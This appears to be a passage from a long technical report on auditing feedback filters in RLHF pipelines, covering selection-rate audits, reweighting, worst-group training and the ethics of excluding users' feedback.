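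Some people fail two rules, so loosening only one doesn't restore their feedback. If someone has had only two conversations, both in Russian, the developer has to loosen both the language filter and the activity minimum to include them. An audit therefore has to test combinations of rules as well as single rules. Loosening the rules also lets spam back in, so someone has to read a sample of the restored feedback before deciding that the cut-off was too strict.

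### Changing only the wording

Mire and colleagues' method of pairing texts that differ only in dialect also works for testing a filter. Other pairs could differ only in another feature, such as whether the text includes an emoji.

Suppose a filter sees 1,000 pairs. It keeps both versions of 700, drops both versions of 220, keeps only the standard version of 60 and keeps only the dialect version of 20. It therefore keeps 760 standard texts and 720 dialect texts, a ratio of 0.95. The wording changed the decision in 80 of the 1,000 pairs, which is visible in the individual pairs but not in the ratio.

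People who use the dialect should write or check the examples, because automatic rewriting can sound unnatural. The test detects only bias related to wording, but people who write differently may also ask about different subjects or send shorter messages, and an activity minimum doesn't depend on the text at all.

Comparing texts that people wrote naturally avoids artificial wording, but those texts also differ in other ways. In Deas and colleagues' main comparison, the web documents in African American Language were about a third shorter on average than those in mainstream English. Length could therefore account for some of the filters' apparent bias toward mainstream English.

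### Audits of web text

Most published audits concern pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns language. Two early audits still have useful designs, although they tested filters from an older generation of models.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's published description. The filter learns to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web pages from random web text, then estimates the probability that each new document is high quality. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers and matched each school to census data for its area.

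Newspapers from richer, more educated and more urban areas got higher scores. The researchers then used a regression on 968 schools to estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. Each effect was small. An extra point on a 100-point scale went with any one of these:

- a doubling of local home values
- a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees
- a fall of 14 percentage points in the county's rural share

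However, the effects add up. By the same estimates, a school in a fully urban county, in an area where homes cost $800,000 and 80% of adults have degrees, would score about 13 points higher than a school in a fully rural county, in an area where homes cost $100,000 and 20% of adults have degrees. Subject matter had a larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food.

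Gururangan and colleagues also checked whether the score measured quality in any other sense. Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. For essays by English learners, the assigned question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' marks did. An audit of a feedback filter could include a similar check of whether the score predicts which complaints are genuine. A gap between groups is much harder to defend if the score doesn't track what the filter is supposed to select.

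The study has two main weaknesses. The census data describes the school's area, not the students who wrote the articles, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation in schools' scores. The study also compared average scores without applying a cut-off, so it doesn't show how much of each school's writing the filter would have removed.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, found a way to use people's own descriptions of themselves. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page and used that page to identify the site's subject, its location and, for individuals, the creator's occupation or other role. They then took another page at random from each site and ran ten filters on these pages, six for quality and four for detecting English. One of the quality filters, a set of rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, removes pages with too few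 words, too much repetition or too many symbols. It produced these differences:

| Removed less often | Removed more often | Ratio of selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors (16%) | Jewelry designers (42%) | 0.69 |
| Law sites (19%) | Women's fashion sites (47%) | 0.65 |
| Individuals (25.9%) | Organizations (28.3%) | 0.97 |
| Northern Europe (26%) | Eastern Asia (31%) | 0.93 |

Chance can't explain the 26-point difference between counsellors and jewelry designers. They come from opposite ends of a list of 780 roles, and comparing that many groups will always turn up some gaps by chance, but every role had at least 1,000 sites. The result for organizations surprised the researchers, who had expected professionally edited text to do better. Many of the organizations' pages were short and repetitive, and pages listing products probably made sense only with their pictures.

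One of the language detectors, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe, but it removed only about 5% of pages overall. If it removed 4% of one group and 9.6% of the other, the ratio of selection rates, which determines how far the kept data shifts, would be 0.94. The ratio of removal rates is still worth reporting because it can expose a fault in a mild filter before someone makes the filter stricter.

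Part of the gap came from subject matter, since 29% of the sites from Eastern Asia belonged to a group about product quality and equipment that filters often scored low. But even within the same subject, all four language detectors gave Asian sites the lowest scores. Some of the pages contained two languages, and others were in English but full of local names. Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately and point out that developers combine them, so the results don't show the total effect of a real pipeline.

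A later audit, *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), tested newer filters by counting how many mentions of named entities, such as people and places, each one removed from a sample of web text. Filtering with a list of sexual terms removed between 1% and 4.2% of these mentions, while filters that favor documents resembling "high-quality" text removed between 11.2% and 44.6%. Most of the toxic content passed the quality filters, so a developer can't justify removing so many mentions on safety grounds.

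*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails (models that block harmful requests or answers) on web sentences that mention a gender or a region of the world. One filter, a list of sexual terms, flagged 76.8% of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged a larger share of the sentences that mentioned transgender people. Two linguistics students read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters flagged.

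These rates can mislead because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. Suppose a web sample contains 1,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the filters together flag 100 about group A and 200 about group B. If the list flags 77 of those about group A and 97 of those about group B, its rates among flagged sentences are 77% and 49%. Across all the sentences, its rates are 7.7% and 9.7%, so it flags sentences about group B more often. An audit should start from everything that entered the filter. Stranisci and colleagues also studied sentences about a group, which other people may have written, while a feedback audit needs data on the writers.

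Audits of feedback filters are much rarer. The closest is Fleisig and colleagues' test of methods for detecting unreliable raters.

### Comparing what people wanted

To tell whether the people the filter kept and dropped had different preferences, the developer needs the average preference of each group, not just the number of people in it. As in the language example, multiplying the gap between the two averages by the share of people dropped gives how far the filter shifted the overall average.

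When a pipeline drops more than 99% of users, as Jin and colleagues' did, the difference between the kept users and all users is almost as large as the difference between the kept and dropped users. For example, if 60% of the kept users and 50% of the dropped users prefer long answers, the kept data overstates the preference for long answers by nearly 10 percentage points.

The developer can invite random samples of kept and dropped users to choose between the same pairs of answers. This works better than inferring preferences from old conversations, because dropped users often have short histories. With about 770 people in each sample, the developer could estimate the gap between the two groups' choices to within 5 percentage points either way. But the developer can't ask people who have left the service, and those who accept the invitation may differ from those who ignore it.

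The answers also have to differ in ways that people care about. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked at whether language models' answers reflect different values, such as religious tradition or economic and physical security. In 60–80% of cases, none of the four answers they sampled from a model leaned toward tradition, and the same was true of security. People choosing between such answers could seem to agree because none of the answers was what they wanted.

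As a remedy, they told one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", without naming the values. The share of answer sets that included a traditional option rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a security-minded option rose from 30% to 53%. An audit could use the same instruction to generate its test answers, perhaps also asking for different lengths and tones.

### Training again with the dropped feedback

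A difference in preferences still might not change the finished model much. The most direct test is to train the model again with the dropped feedback restored:

1. Before running any filter, set aside a random group of users for testing, including people the filters would drop.
2. Train one model on the filtered data.
3. Train a second model on the same amount of data, but replace part of it with feedback from dropped users.
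4. Let the test users compare the two models' answers without knowing which is which, and report the results separately for each group.

The training runs should use equal amounts of data, because otherwise any improvement could come from having more of it. Two runs on identical data also differ slightly, so the developer should repeat each run a few times. Using a small model is cheaper, although the result may not carry over to a larger one.

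If the second model does better among dropped users and no worse among the rest, the filter was harming the dropped users without benefiting anyone else. If it does better for one group and worse for the other, the developer has to decide whose satisfaction counts for more. If it does about the same for both groups, the dropped feedback may have been noise, or it may have resembled the feedback already in the data.

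The closest published evidence comes from two experiments that varied the number of users. Jin and colleagues' model trained on data from 1,268 users did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from 10 heavy users, and improved faster as the data grew.

Peng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with their reward model. They built two series of training sets from WildChat, matched in size, but one series had ten times as many users as the other. At every size they tried, the reward model trained on more users picked the correct answer more often on RM-Bench, a standard test for reward models.

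Both results suggest that removing people does harm even when the amount of data stays the same, but they don't show why. Ten people repeat themselves more than 1,268 do, so the larger group may have helped by bringing more varied requests rather than more varied tastes. RM-Bench covers subjects such as math, code and safety, where tastes matter less than they do for style. The 10 users in the first experiment were all heavy users, so the two groups also differed in the kind of user.

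More importantly, neither experiment tested which groups were missing. A set of 1,268 programmers who all write in English would count as diverse by this measure. Testing for a missing group would require two sets with the same number of users, one drawn only from people who passed the filters and the other partly from people who didn't.

Another of Jin and colleagues' measures has the same limit. They took 500 requests from their own training data and 500 from each of two datasets labeled by paid raters, then calculated how much the requests in each set differed from one another. Their set scored 0.865, and the other two scored 0.848 and 0.751. Their filtered data therefore still covered a wide range of requests, but a few hundred people can produce a range that wide.

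Some of the results bear indirectly on light users, who often send one request and leave. On opening requests, the model trained on rewrites beat ChatGPT's original answers 57.0% of the time, compared with 36.3% for the original Llama. On later messages, the rates were 49.9% and 30.9%. It is mildly reassuring that the gains were not limited to long exchanges, but the opening requests came from people with at least ten conversations, who may want different things from someone who visits once.

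### When the groups are unknown

All of this requires knowing who belongs to which group, which developers often don't know. Public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographic information, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government site where people compare chatbots' answers without creating an account. To protect privacy and make it easier to take part, the site collects no information about age, occupation or education, so its operators can't tell whether one kind of user is behind a preference in the data.

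Developers can start with groups they already know about. Ordinary logs record language, country, device type, message length and number of active days, and several of the filters act on these directly. An audit by device or language won't reveal every bias, but it is far better than no audit at all.

Guessing demographics from people's writing is riskier. Deas and colleagues used a classifier to find African American Language in web text, then had native speakers check some of the results. The speakers found recognizable features of the language in 45% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Raising the threshold therefore made the labels worse. Many of the mistakes were lists of search terms or rappers' names.

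Wrong labels can also hide bias. Suppose a filter keeps real African American Language at half the rate of other text. If only 45% of the texts with that label are real examples, and the filter treats the rest normally, the measured ratio is

0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 1 = 0.78

If only 23% are real, the measured ratio is 0.89, and a filter with a true ratio of 0.50 passes the four-fifths test.

Another option is to run the filter on a dataset whose contributors have already described themselves, such as PRISM or Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment, which has samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. This works for language filters and reward models, but it reveals little about activity limits or bot checks because the contributors were in a study and didn't behave like ordinary users.

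A developer could also ask a sample of users to describe themselves voluntarily and store the answers separately from their conversations. This risks creating the sensitive records that privacy rules are meant to prevent. Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking writers' demographics at scale involves invasive surveillance. Lucy and colleagues chose not to study race or gender, partly because they risked guessing wrong.

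Even a table of totals can expose someone. If it shows that a bot check removed the only two users from a small town, anyone who knows them learns that the check flagged their accounts. The usual protection is to merge or leave out small groups, but those are often the groups a biased filter would harm most. Stranisci and colleagues analyzed only regions with at least 50 sentences, which excluded 7 of 17 regions from their main results. A developer can examine small groups internally without publishing the figures, or have people read all the feedback the filter removed from those groups, which is more informative than a ratio when a group has only 30 members.

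### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can audit a pipeline if both the data and the rules are public. WildChat is public, so another team could apply all of Jin and colleagues' rules for users and conversations, except the unpublished check for meaningful feedback, and publish a table showing how much data the rules remove from each country.

Outsiders can usually test only the finished model behind a commercial chatbot. Zhang and colleagues tested 21 models this way and found that the values in their English answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. That is good evidence of a mismatch, but it doesn't show the cause, because the pretraining data, the paid raters, the company's instructions and the feedback filters could all have contributed.

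Disclosure rules help only a little. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The rule has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and models already on the EU market have until August 2, 2027. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin enforcing it on August 2, 2026. The Commission's template for the summary covers every stage of training and includes a question about whether the developer used data from people's interactions with its models or other services. It has no question about how many users the developer removed, or which ones, so a company could fill it in correctly without mentioning an activity minimum.

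California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, comes closer. It requires developers of generative AI to state whether they cleaned or modified their datasets and for what purpose. But a developer could probably comply with a sentence about removing low-quality conversations, and readers couldn't calculate selection rates from that.

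## Correcting for the people left out

Once an audit has measured each group's selection rate, a developer can use the rates to correct the data without collecting more. The standard method is inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to people from groups with lower selection rates. It can't help a group if nobody in it passed the filter, so developers may also have to change the filter, recruit people or train the model differently.

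### Weighting the feedback that survives

Each kept item gets the weight

weight = 1 / P(kept | group)

In the first section's example, 55% of 1,000 users prefer short answers, and the filter keeps 10% of them and 20% of the rest. The 55 remaining users who prefer short answers each get a weight of 10, and the other 90 each get a weight of 5. The weights add up to 550 and 450, so the share preferring short answers rises from 38% back to 55%.

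During training, the developer multiplies each pair's loss (the error that training tries to reduce) by its weight, so a pair with a weight of 10 has the same effect as ten copies of it. The short answer then scores higher than the long one again, as it would if everyone's feedback were included.

Unequal weights make the result noisier. The effective sample size measures how much:

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / (55 × 10² + 90 × 5²) = 129

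Weighting reduces the precision of the average over the 145 people left after filtering to about that of a plain average over 129 people.

The cost is much higher when selection rates are further apart. Suppose a group makes up 20% of 100,000 users, and a filter keeps 0.1% of the group and 1% of everyone else. That leaves 20 people with a weight of 1,000 and 800 with a weight of 100. A developer can reduce the noise by capping the largest weights, but this brings back some of the bias:

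| Weights | Group's share of the total weight | Effective sample size, out of 820 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 820 |
| Capped at 300 | 7.0% | 755 |
| Full | 20% | 357 |

With full weights, two bots among those 20 survivors would count as much as 20 ordinary users. *Selection Bias Correction in Retail Intelligence* (2026) capped its weights at the 95th percentile, but the same rule would cancel the correction here. More than 95% of survivors have a weight of 100, so the cap would leave everybody with a weight of 100.

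### Where weighting fails

If a group's feedback has no chance of passing the filter, the formula divides by zero. An English-only rule removes all feedback from people who write only in Russian, so the developer has none to give extra weight to. The developer could instead give more weight to Russian speakers who sometimes write in English, but they may want different things from those who write only in Russian.

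*Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025) used weighting to estimate how hiring managers would have scored applicants who never reached them, and notes that this requires some randomness in who gets through. Most feedback filters are fixed rules, but a developer can add randomness by exempting a random 2% of users. Feedback from someone who fails the filter then has a 2% chance of being kept, so it gets a weight of 50 if it is. An exempted spam account gets the same weight, so someone should read the exempted feedback before the developer trains on it.

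Weighting also relies on the kept members of a group resembling the dropped ones. The example above avoided this problem by grouping users by the preference itself, but a developer rarely knows what dropped users prefer and has to group them by something else, such as device. Suppose 420 of 600 phone users and 130 of 400 computer users prefer short answers. The same filter keeps 78 phone users and 67 computer users. Weighting by device raises the share who prefer short answers only from 38% to 40%, because the filter still keeps them half as often as other users of the same device.

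*Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) found a similar shortfall in a different setting. Some tests of models' written reasoning use only the problems a model answered correctly, which can skew the result. Weighting by the number of reasoning steps removed 23% of the gap between those problems and the full set, and a more flexible weighting removed 34%.

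Weighting is poorly suited to correcting for activity minimums, because heavy Copilot users already differed from light ones in their early conversations. In WildChat, Hicke and Tomlinson found a jump in messages per conversation and sentence length between people active on one day and people active on two or more. So giving extra weight to people who barely passed the minimum may not recover what one-time visitors wanted.

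Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, tested weighting on reward models. They simulated users who copy some of the answers they like and do nothing about the rest, then measured how well each model recovered the real ratings. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
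| Plain weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| SDR, a refined form of weighting | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| ImplicitRM, their own method | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Plain weighting made the model worse on one dataset and helped a little on another. Wang and colleagues think this is because these methods treat every uncopied answer as one the user disliked. ImplicitRM instead estimates the chance that the user liked the answer but didn't copy it. That could help account for satisfied users who leave no feedback, though real users may not behave like the simulated ones.

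### Alternatives to weighting

The other corrections require different information and have different costs:

| Correction | Does the developer need to know people's groups? | Can it help a group that the filter removes completely? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower weights for doubtful feedback | No | Yes, if it replaces the filter | More spam |
| A cut-off for each group | Yes | Yes | More spam from some groups |
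| Recruiting quotas | Yes | Yes | Money, and participants who aren't ordinary users |
| Training for the worst-off group | Usually | No | Often worse results on average |
| Separate or personalized models | Yes, or a history for each person | No | Little data for each model |

### Lower weights instead of deletion

A developer who doubts a preference pair can keep it but let it count for less. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number that falls smoothly as the chosen answer looks more biased. When the number reaches zero, the formula gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred whatever the scores are, so the pair has no effect on training.

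In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) trained a small network to set the weights. Its inputs are the scores that the model being trained implicitly gives the two answers. The network learns to choose weights that keep the model's judgments consistent when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back.

To test it, they swapped the preferred and rejected answers in some of the pairs and trained Llama 2 7B on the result. GPT-5.1 then compared its answers with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO:

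| Data | Pairs swapped | Average weight of correct pairs | Average weight of swapped pairs | Wins against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 61.6% |
| Reddit summaries | 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 61.1% |
| Dialogue | 20% | 0.54 | 0.39 | 65.1% |
| Dialogue | 40% | 0.52 | 0.50 | 40.6% |

Many comparisons were ties, so even in the last row the method won more often than it lost. But by then the network could barely distinguish correct pairs from swapped ones. None of the rival methods simply deleted doubtful pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that lower weights work better than deletion.

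The swapped pairs were also chosen at random, whereas people with unusual tastes disagree with the majority consistently. If pairs from a 20% minority got the same weights as the swapped pairs in the first row, the minority's influence would fall to about 10%. Deleting the pairs would reduce it to zero, so weighting is better, but the loss is still large.

Weights can also target a bias that runs through a whole dataset. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) corrects reward models by reweighting pairs without discarding any of them. It cites research showing that people chose the longer answer 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets, and that reward models exaggerated this tendency. Some of those people presumably did want longer answers, so a developer who reweights too far would override a real preference.

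### Separate cut-offs and recruiting quotas

If a reward model gives one group's feedback lower scores, the developer can lower the cut-off for that group. In the audit example with two bell curves, a single cut-off kept 10% of group A and 6.3% of group B. Lowering group B's cut-off by a quarter of a standard deviation would keep 10% of each group.

Keeping the same share of feedback from each group helps if the reward model is biased, but it lets spam through if one group sends more of it. Suppose 5% of group A's feedback and 30% of group B's is spam. A perfect filter would keep 95% of group A's feedback and 70% of group B's. If it had to keep 95% of both, about a quarter of the feedback kept from group B would be spam. A better target is to keep the same share of *genuine* feedback from each group, which requires people to label a sample from both.

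The developer also has to know which cut-off applies to each person. For dialects, that might require an unreliable guess about sensitive information. One adjustment per dialect wouldn't be enough, because the direction of the bias varied by subject in Elle's tests.

Recruiting quotas avoid the filter by collecting feedback until each group reaches a set number of people. They can include people who write only in Russian or have never used the service. They also reduce noise. If only 20 people from a group pass the filter, the estimated share who prefer short answers could be off by about 22 percentage points either way. With 200 recruits, the margin is about 7 points. But recruits cost money and may not behave like ordinary users. Quotas for age and gender also don't balance light and heavy users, which requires a separate quota for activity.

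### Training for the worst-off group

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so it can do well overall while serving a small group badly. Training for the worst-off group minimizes the loss of whichever group currently has the highest. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, do this by repeating four steps:

1. Draw a preference pair and calculate the model's loss on it.
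2. Raise the weight of that person's group, by more if the loss is high.
3. Rescale the groups' weights so that they add up to one.
4. Update the model, multiplying the pair's effect by its group's weight.

They also adjust for group size, so that small groups aren't at a disadvantage. In their simulations, weighting by size alone helped when groups differed mainly in size, but did nothing when groups of equal size differed in how hard their preferences were to learn. Worst-group training helped in both cases.

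They then trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Worst-group training improved accuracy for the group with the worst results and narrowed the gaps between countries. Two groups started out behind: Egypt and Japan, if the paper numbers the groups in the order it lists the countries. Both had more data than average, so weighting by size would have reduced their influence. But the test only measured whether the model ranked a country's most popular survey answer above another answer, which is very different from judging a chatbot's replies.

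The method can be too generous to small groups. If 90% of people want a short answer, 10% want a long one and the model can't tell which group a user is in, the method scores both answers equally because that is the best result for the worst-off group. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method can lower average performance, and they offer a setting that balances average performance against results for the worst-off group. They also put each person's group in the prompt, which lets the model answer the groups differently, but a real service would then need to know a user's group whenever they asked a question.

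A group with very little data can still do badly. An earlier method, MaxMin-RLHF, trains a separate reward model for each group and then trains the language model for the group with the lowest reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that it needed a minority of about 20% to come close to treating both groups equally. Their alternative learns features of answers from everybody, like Barreto and colleagues' reward model, but learns how much each feature matters to a group instead of to one person. These are the minority's average satisfaction scores in two tests with simulated preferences:

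| Minority's share | Film reviews, separate models | Film reviews, shared features | Math, separate models | Math, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helped most when the minority was small, and in math it did slightly worse at 20%. The researchers designed the groups to have something in common, such as a preference for correct answers, so the benefit could be smaller for groups with less in common.

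*APPA* (2026) criticizes worst-group methods for concentrating each update on one group and discarding what the others contribute. It gives every group some weight at each step and uses federated learning, which trains on each group's data without collecting it centrally. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found that a similar adaptive weighting gave the fairest results without much loss elsewhere. That study also used Gemma 2B and multiple-choice survey questions, so it is only early evidence that the approach would work for open-ended chat.

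### Separate and personalized models

All of these methods still produce one model for everyone unless the prompt includes information about the user. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) argues that fixes after deployment treat only the symptoms, and that the reward model should preserve the differences between groups. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes one way to do this, which is to learn a shared map of preferences along with a reward function for each person or subgroup.

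Training a fully separate model for each group splits the data into small pieces. In Mukherjee and colleagues' analysis, the upper limit on a separate model's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data from its group. For a group that supplies 1% of the pairs, that limit is roughly ten times as high as it would be with the whole dataset. Personalized models have even less data for each person, and the existing methods that Ryan and colleagues tested predicted choices less accurately than an ordinary shared model. Personalized models also require the service to store a history or profile of each user, and they offer little to someone whose history the filter has deleted.

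### When poorly served users leave

A biased model can also reduce the supply of feedback. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe a loop in which a group gets poor results, some of its members leave, and the next model has less of their data to learn from. For each group,

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

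If the share of users who stay each month is constant, a group's size settles at monthly new users / (1 − share who stay). When 1,000 people join each of two groups every month, and 90% of the first and 80% of the second stay, the groups settle at 10,000 and 5,000 users. If the next model suits the larger group better, and the shares change to 95% and 70%, the groups settle at 20,000 and about 3,300. The smaller group then makes up 14% of users, even though equal numbers join.

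One group can come to dominate the training data even when two groups start out nearly equal. In a simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues gave two groups the same size and nearly the same accuracy. Random fluctuations made one slightly smaller, training then favored the larger one, and after 500 rounds almost all the data came from one group.

An activity minimum of three conversations makes the loop harder to notice, because it excludes anyone who leaves after one bad answer. Weighting the data to match current users doesn't reverse the loop, since the people who left aren't among them. Weighting it to match everyone who joined would give the two groups in the example equal weight again, provided that those who stayed want roughly what those who left wanted.

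Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy, distributionally robust optimization, doesn't require anyone's group. It minimizes the average of

(loss − η)² if the loss is above η, and 0 otherwise

Training ignores examples with a loss below a threshold, η, and concentrates on the model's worst failures by squaring the amount by which each remaining loss exceeds η. If η is 0.5, a loss of 0.7 contributes 0.04 and a loss of 1.5 contributes 1, or 25 times as much. The developer chooses the smallest group size to protect, and the method limits the average loss of every group at least that large, whoever is in it.

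They tested this on autocomplete systems for tweets in African American English and Standard American English. A thousand online workers each retyped ten tweets with one of the systems, rated it and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the groups would change over time. The remedy raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would stay from 70% to 85%, with a slight drop for the majority. By the formula above, that increase in retention would double the group's eventual size. But nobody left a service in this experiment, and the researchers assigned people a dialect to type instead of recruiting its speakers.

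The main danger is that spam and mistakes also have high losses. Qu and colleagues' method tends to lower the weight of a pair that contradicts what the model has learned, while Hashimoto and colleagues' method raises it. A careless clicker's pair should get less weight and a pair from someone the model serves badly should get more, but the loss alone can't distinguish the two. Hashimoto and colleagues leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. A developer would need other evidence, such as whether the same person makes the same choice when asked again.

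## When leaving feedback out is justified

Even a developer with good evidence about who is careless will sometimes drop genuine feedback or keep junk. Philosophers of science call the chance of such errors inductive risk. A stricter cut-off removes more junk but also more genuine feedback. Developers can test how often each error happens, but choosing a cut-off also requires judging which error is worse.

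### One cut-off and two costs

Rudner (1953) points out in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. Someone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. People should be much more confident before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

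For a bot filter, the hypothesis is that an account is automated. Let p be the probability that this is true, K the cost of keeping a bot and D the cost of dropping a person. Dropping the account has the lower expected cost when

p × K > (1 − p) × D, or equivalently p > D / (D + K)

If keeping a bot is as bad as dropping a person, the developer should drop accounts that are more than 50% likely to be bots. If keeping a bot is four times as bad, the cut-off falls to 20%, and if dropping a person is four times as bad, it rises to 80%.

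Suppose a detector gives 600 accounts a 5% chance of being bots, 200 accounts a 30% chance, 100 accounts a 60% chance and another 100 a 95% chance. If these probabilities are right, 245 of the 1,000 accounts are bots. The last three columns show the total cost of the mistakes:

| Accounts dropped | People dropped | Bots kept | Equally bad | Keeping a bot four times as bad | Dropping a person four times as bad |
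|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 150 | 155 | 605 | 170 |
| 200 | 45 | 90 | 135 | 405 | 270 |
| 400 | 185 | 30 | 215 | 305 | 770 |

Three developers with the same detector and the same accounts could therefore reasonably drop 100, 200 or 400 of them.

Dropping someone's feedback also does more harm if the people dropped by mistake come mostly from one small group.

*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) describes a similar problem in classifying rat liver slides. Experts evaluated the same slides from a 1978 study of the pollutant dioxin at least three times and got different results. In the 1990 evaluation, seven pathologists couldn't agree on how to classify the abnormalities and decided by majority vote. Counting doubtful cases as harmless could make regulation too weak, and counting them as cancer could make it needlessly strict. Most of the doubtful slides came from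 rats on the higher doses, so either choice would bias the result in a predictable direction. If they had been spread evenly across the exposed and unexposed rats, the errors would have roughly canceled out. A feedback filter has the same problem if the borderline messages, such as short or indirect complaints, come mostly from one group.

Some philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, have argued that scientists should leave these judgments to whoever applies their results. An engineer would then report the probability that an account is a bot, and someone else would choose the cut-off. Rudner answered this kind of objection by arguing that reporting a probability already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is correct. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion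 on other grounds.

Douglas's more practical answer is that scientists make many of these choices early on, including whether to discard data as unreliable, and the people who use the results never get to weigh them. For example, the standard release of WildChat-1M already leaves out the conversations that toxicity detectors flagged, so a team that downloads it can't weigh that choice. If a developer stores each record with its score instead of deleting the low-scoring ones, later users can choose their own cut-off.

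### Five grounds for exclusion

A developer can object to feedback because it doesn't show what anyone wants, or because it shows a preference the developer objects to.

| Ground | What it objects to | Filters that rest on it |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback isn't from a person | The evidence | Bot checks, template rules, upper limits on activity |
| The person wasn't paying attention | The evidence | Attention checks, time limits, agreement scores |
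| The person lacks knowledge that the question needs | The evidence, on questions of fact | Comprehension quizzes, panels of experts |
| The request is harmful | The preference | Toxicity filters, corrections to complaints about refusals |
| Including the person costs too much | Neither | Many language restrictions and activity minimums |

Dropping a script's output wrongs nobody, because a script has no preferences. When one person runs ten accounts, there is a reason not to count all ten. A voting method is "false-name-proof" if nobody can gain by taking part under several names, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that this matters for votes held over the internet. But the person still has a preference, which justifies counting it once, and an upper limit that deletes all their feedback doesn't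 count it at all.

Inattention affects particular judgments. Someone who clicks at random while watching television may write a careful complaint the next morning, so inattention usually justifies dropping individual records, and justifies dropping the person only if most of their records are careless. The evidence of carelessness also has to be independent of the person's opinions. Otherwise, a filter meant to catch carelessness can reject feedback for the preference it expresses, as can happen with agreement scores. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether developers could abuse their power to correct for human error in order "to intentionally remove inconvenient feedback", but a filter can also remove such feedback unintentionally.

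A rater's lack of knowledge is a reason to leave out their feedback only on questions that require that knowledge. If a user thanks a chatbot for a wrong drug dose, the thanks is no evidence that the dose was right, but it may be good evidence that the explanation was easy to follow. The developer could have a pharmacist check the dose and still use the user's feedback on style. Conitzer and colleagues mention a milder option than exclusion, giving experienced raters more weight. This would violate anonymity, the usual democratic rule that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. They leave open whether the rule should apply to AI.

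Feedback on a harmful request can be left out even when it clearly shows what the user wants. If a man complains that a chatbot wouldn't help him track his ex-wife's phone, the developer should refuse to learn from the complaint because helping him would harm her. That reason doesn't extend to his feedback on other requests. If he says that a recipe was too long, his complaint is as good as anyone else's, so the risk of harm justifies filtering individual records much better than it justifies filtering out users.

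Researchers also need to defend their definition of harm. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that they report what they constrain, who defined the constraint and whether it suppresses some populations more than others. Peng and colleagues' check, for example, covered both erotica and violent crime, though the argument from harm to others is far weaker for erotica.

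Developers can justifiably leave out feedback that is too difficult or expensive to process, but that doesn't mean the feedback is bad. A complaint in Russian may be excellent evidence of a reasonable preference, even if a small company has nobody who can read it. Many minimum-activity requirements also rest on practicality, since one complaint does show what somebody wants, and a long history is more convenient to use.

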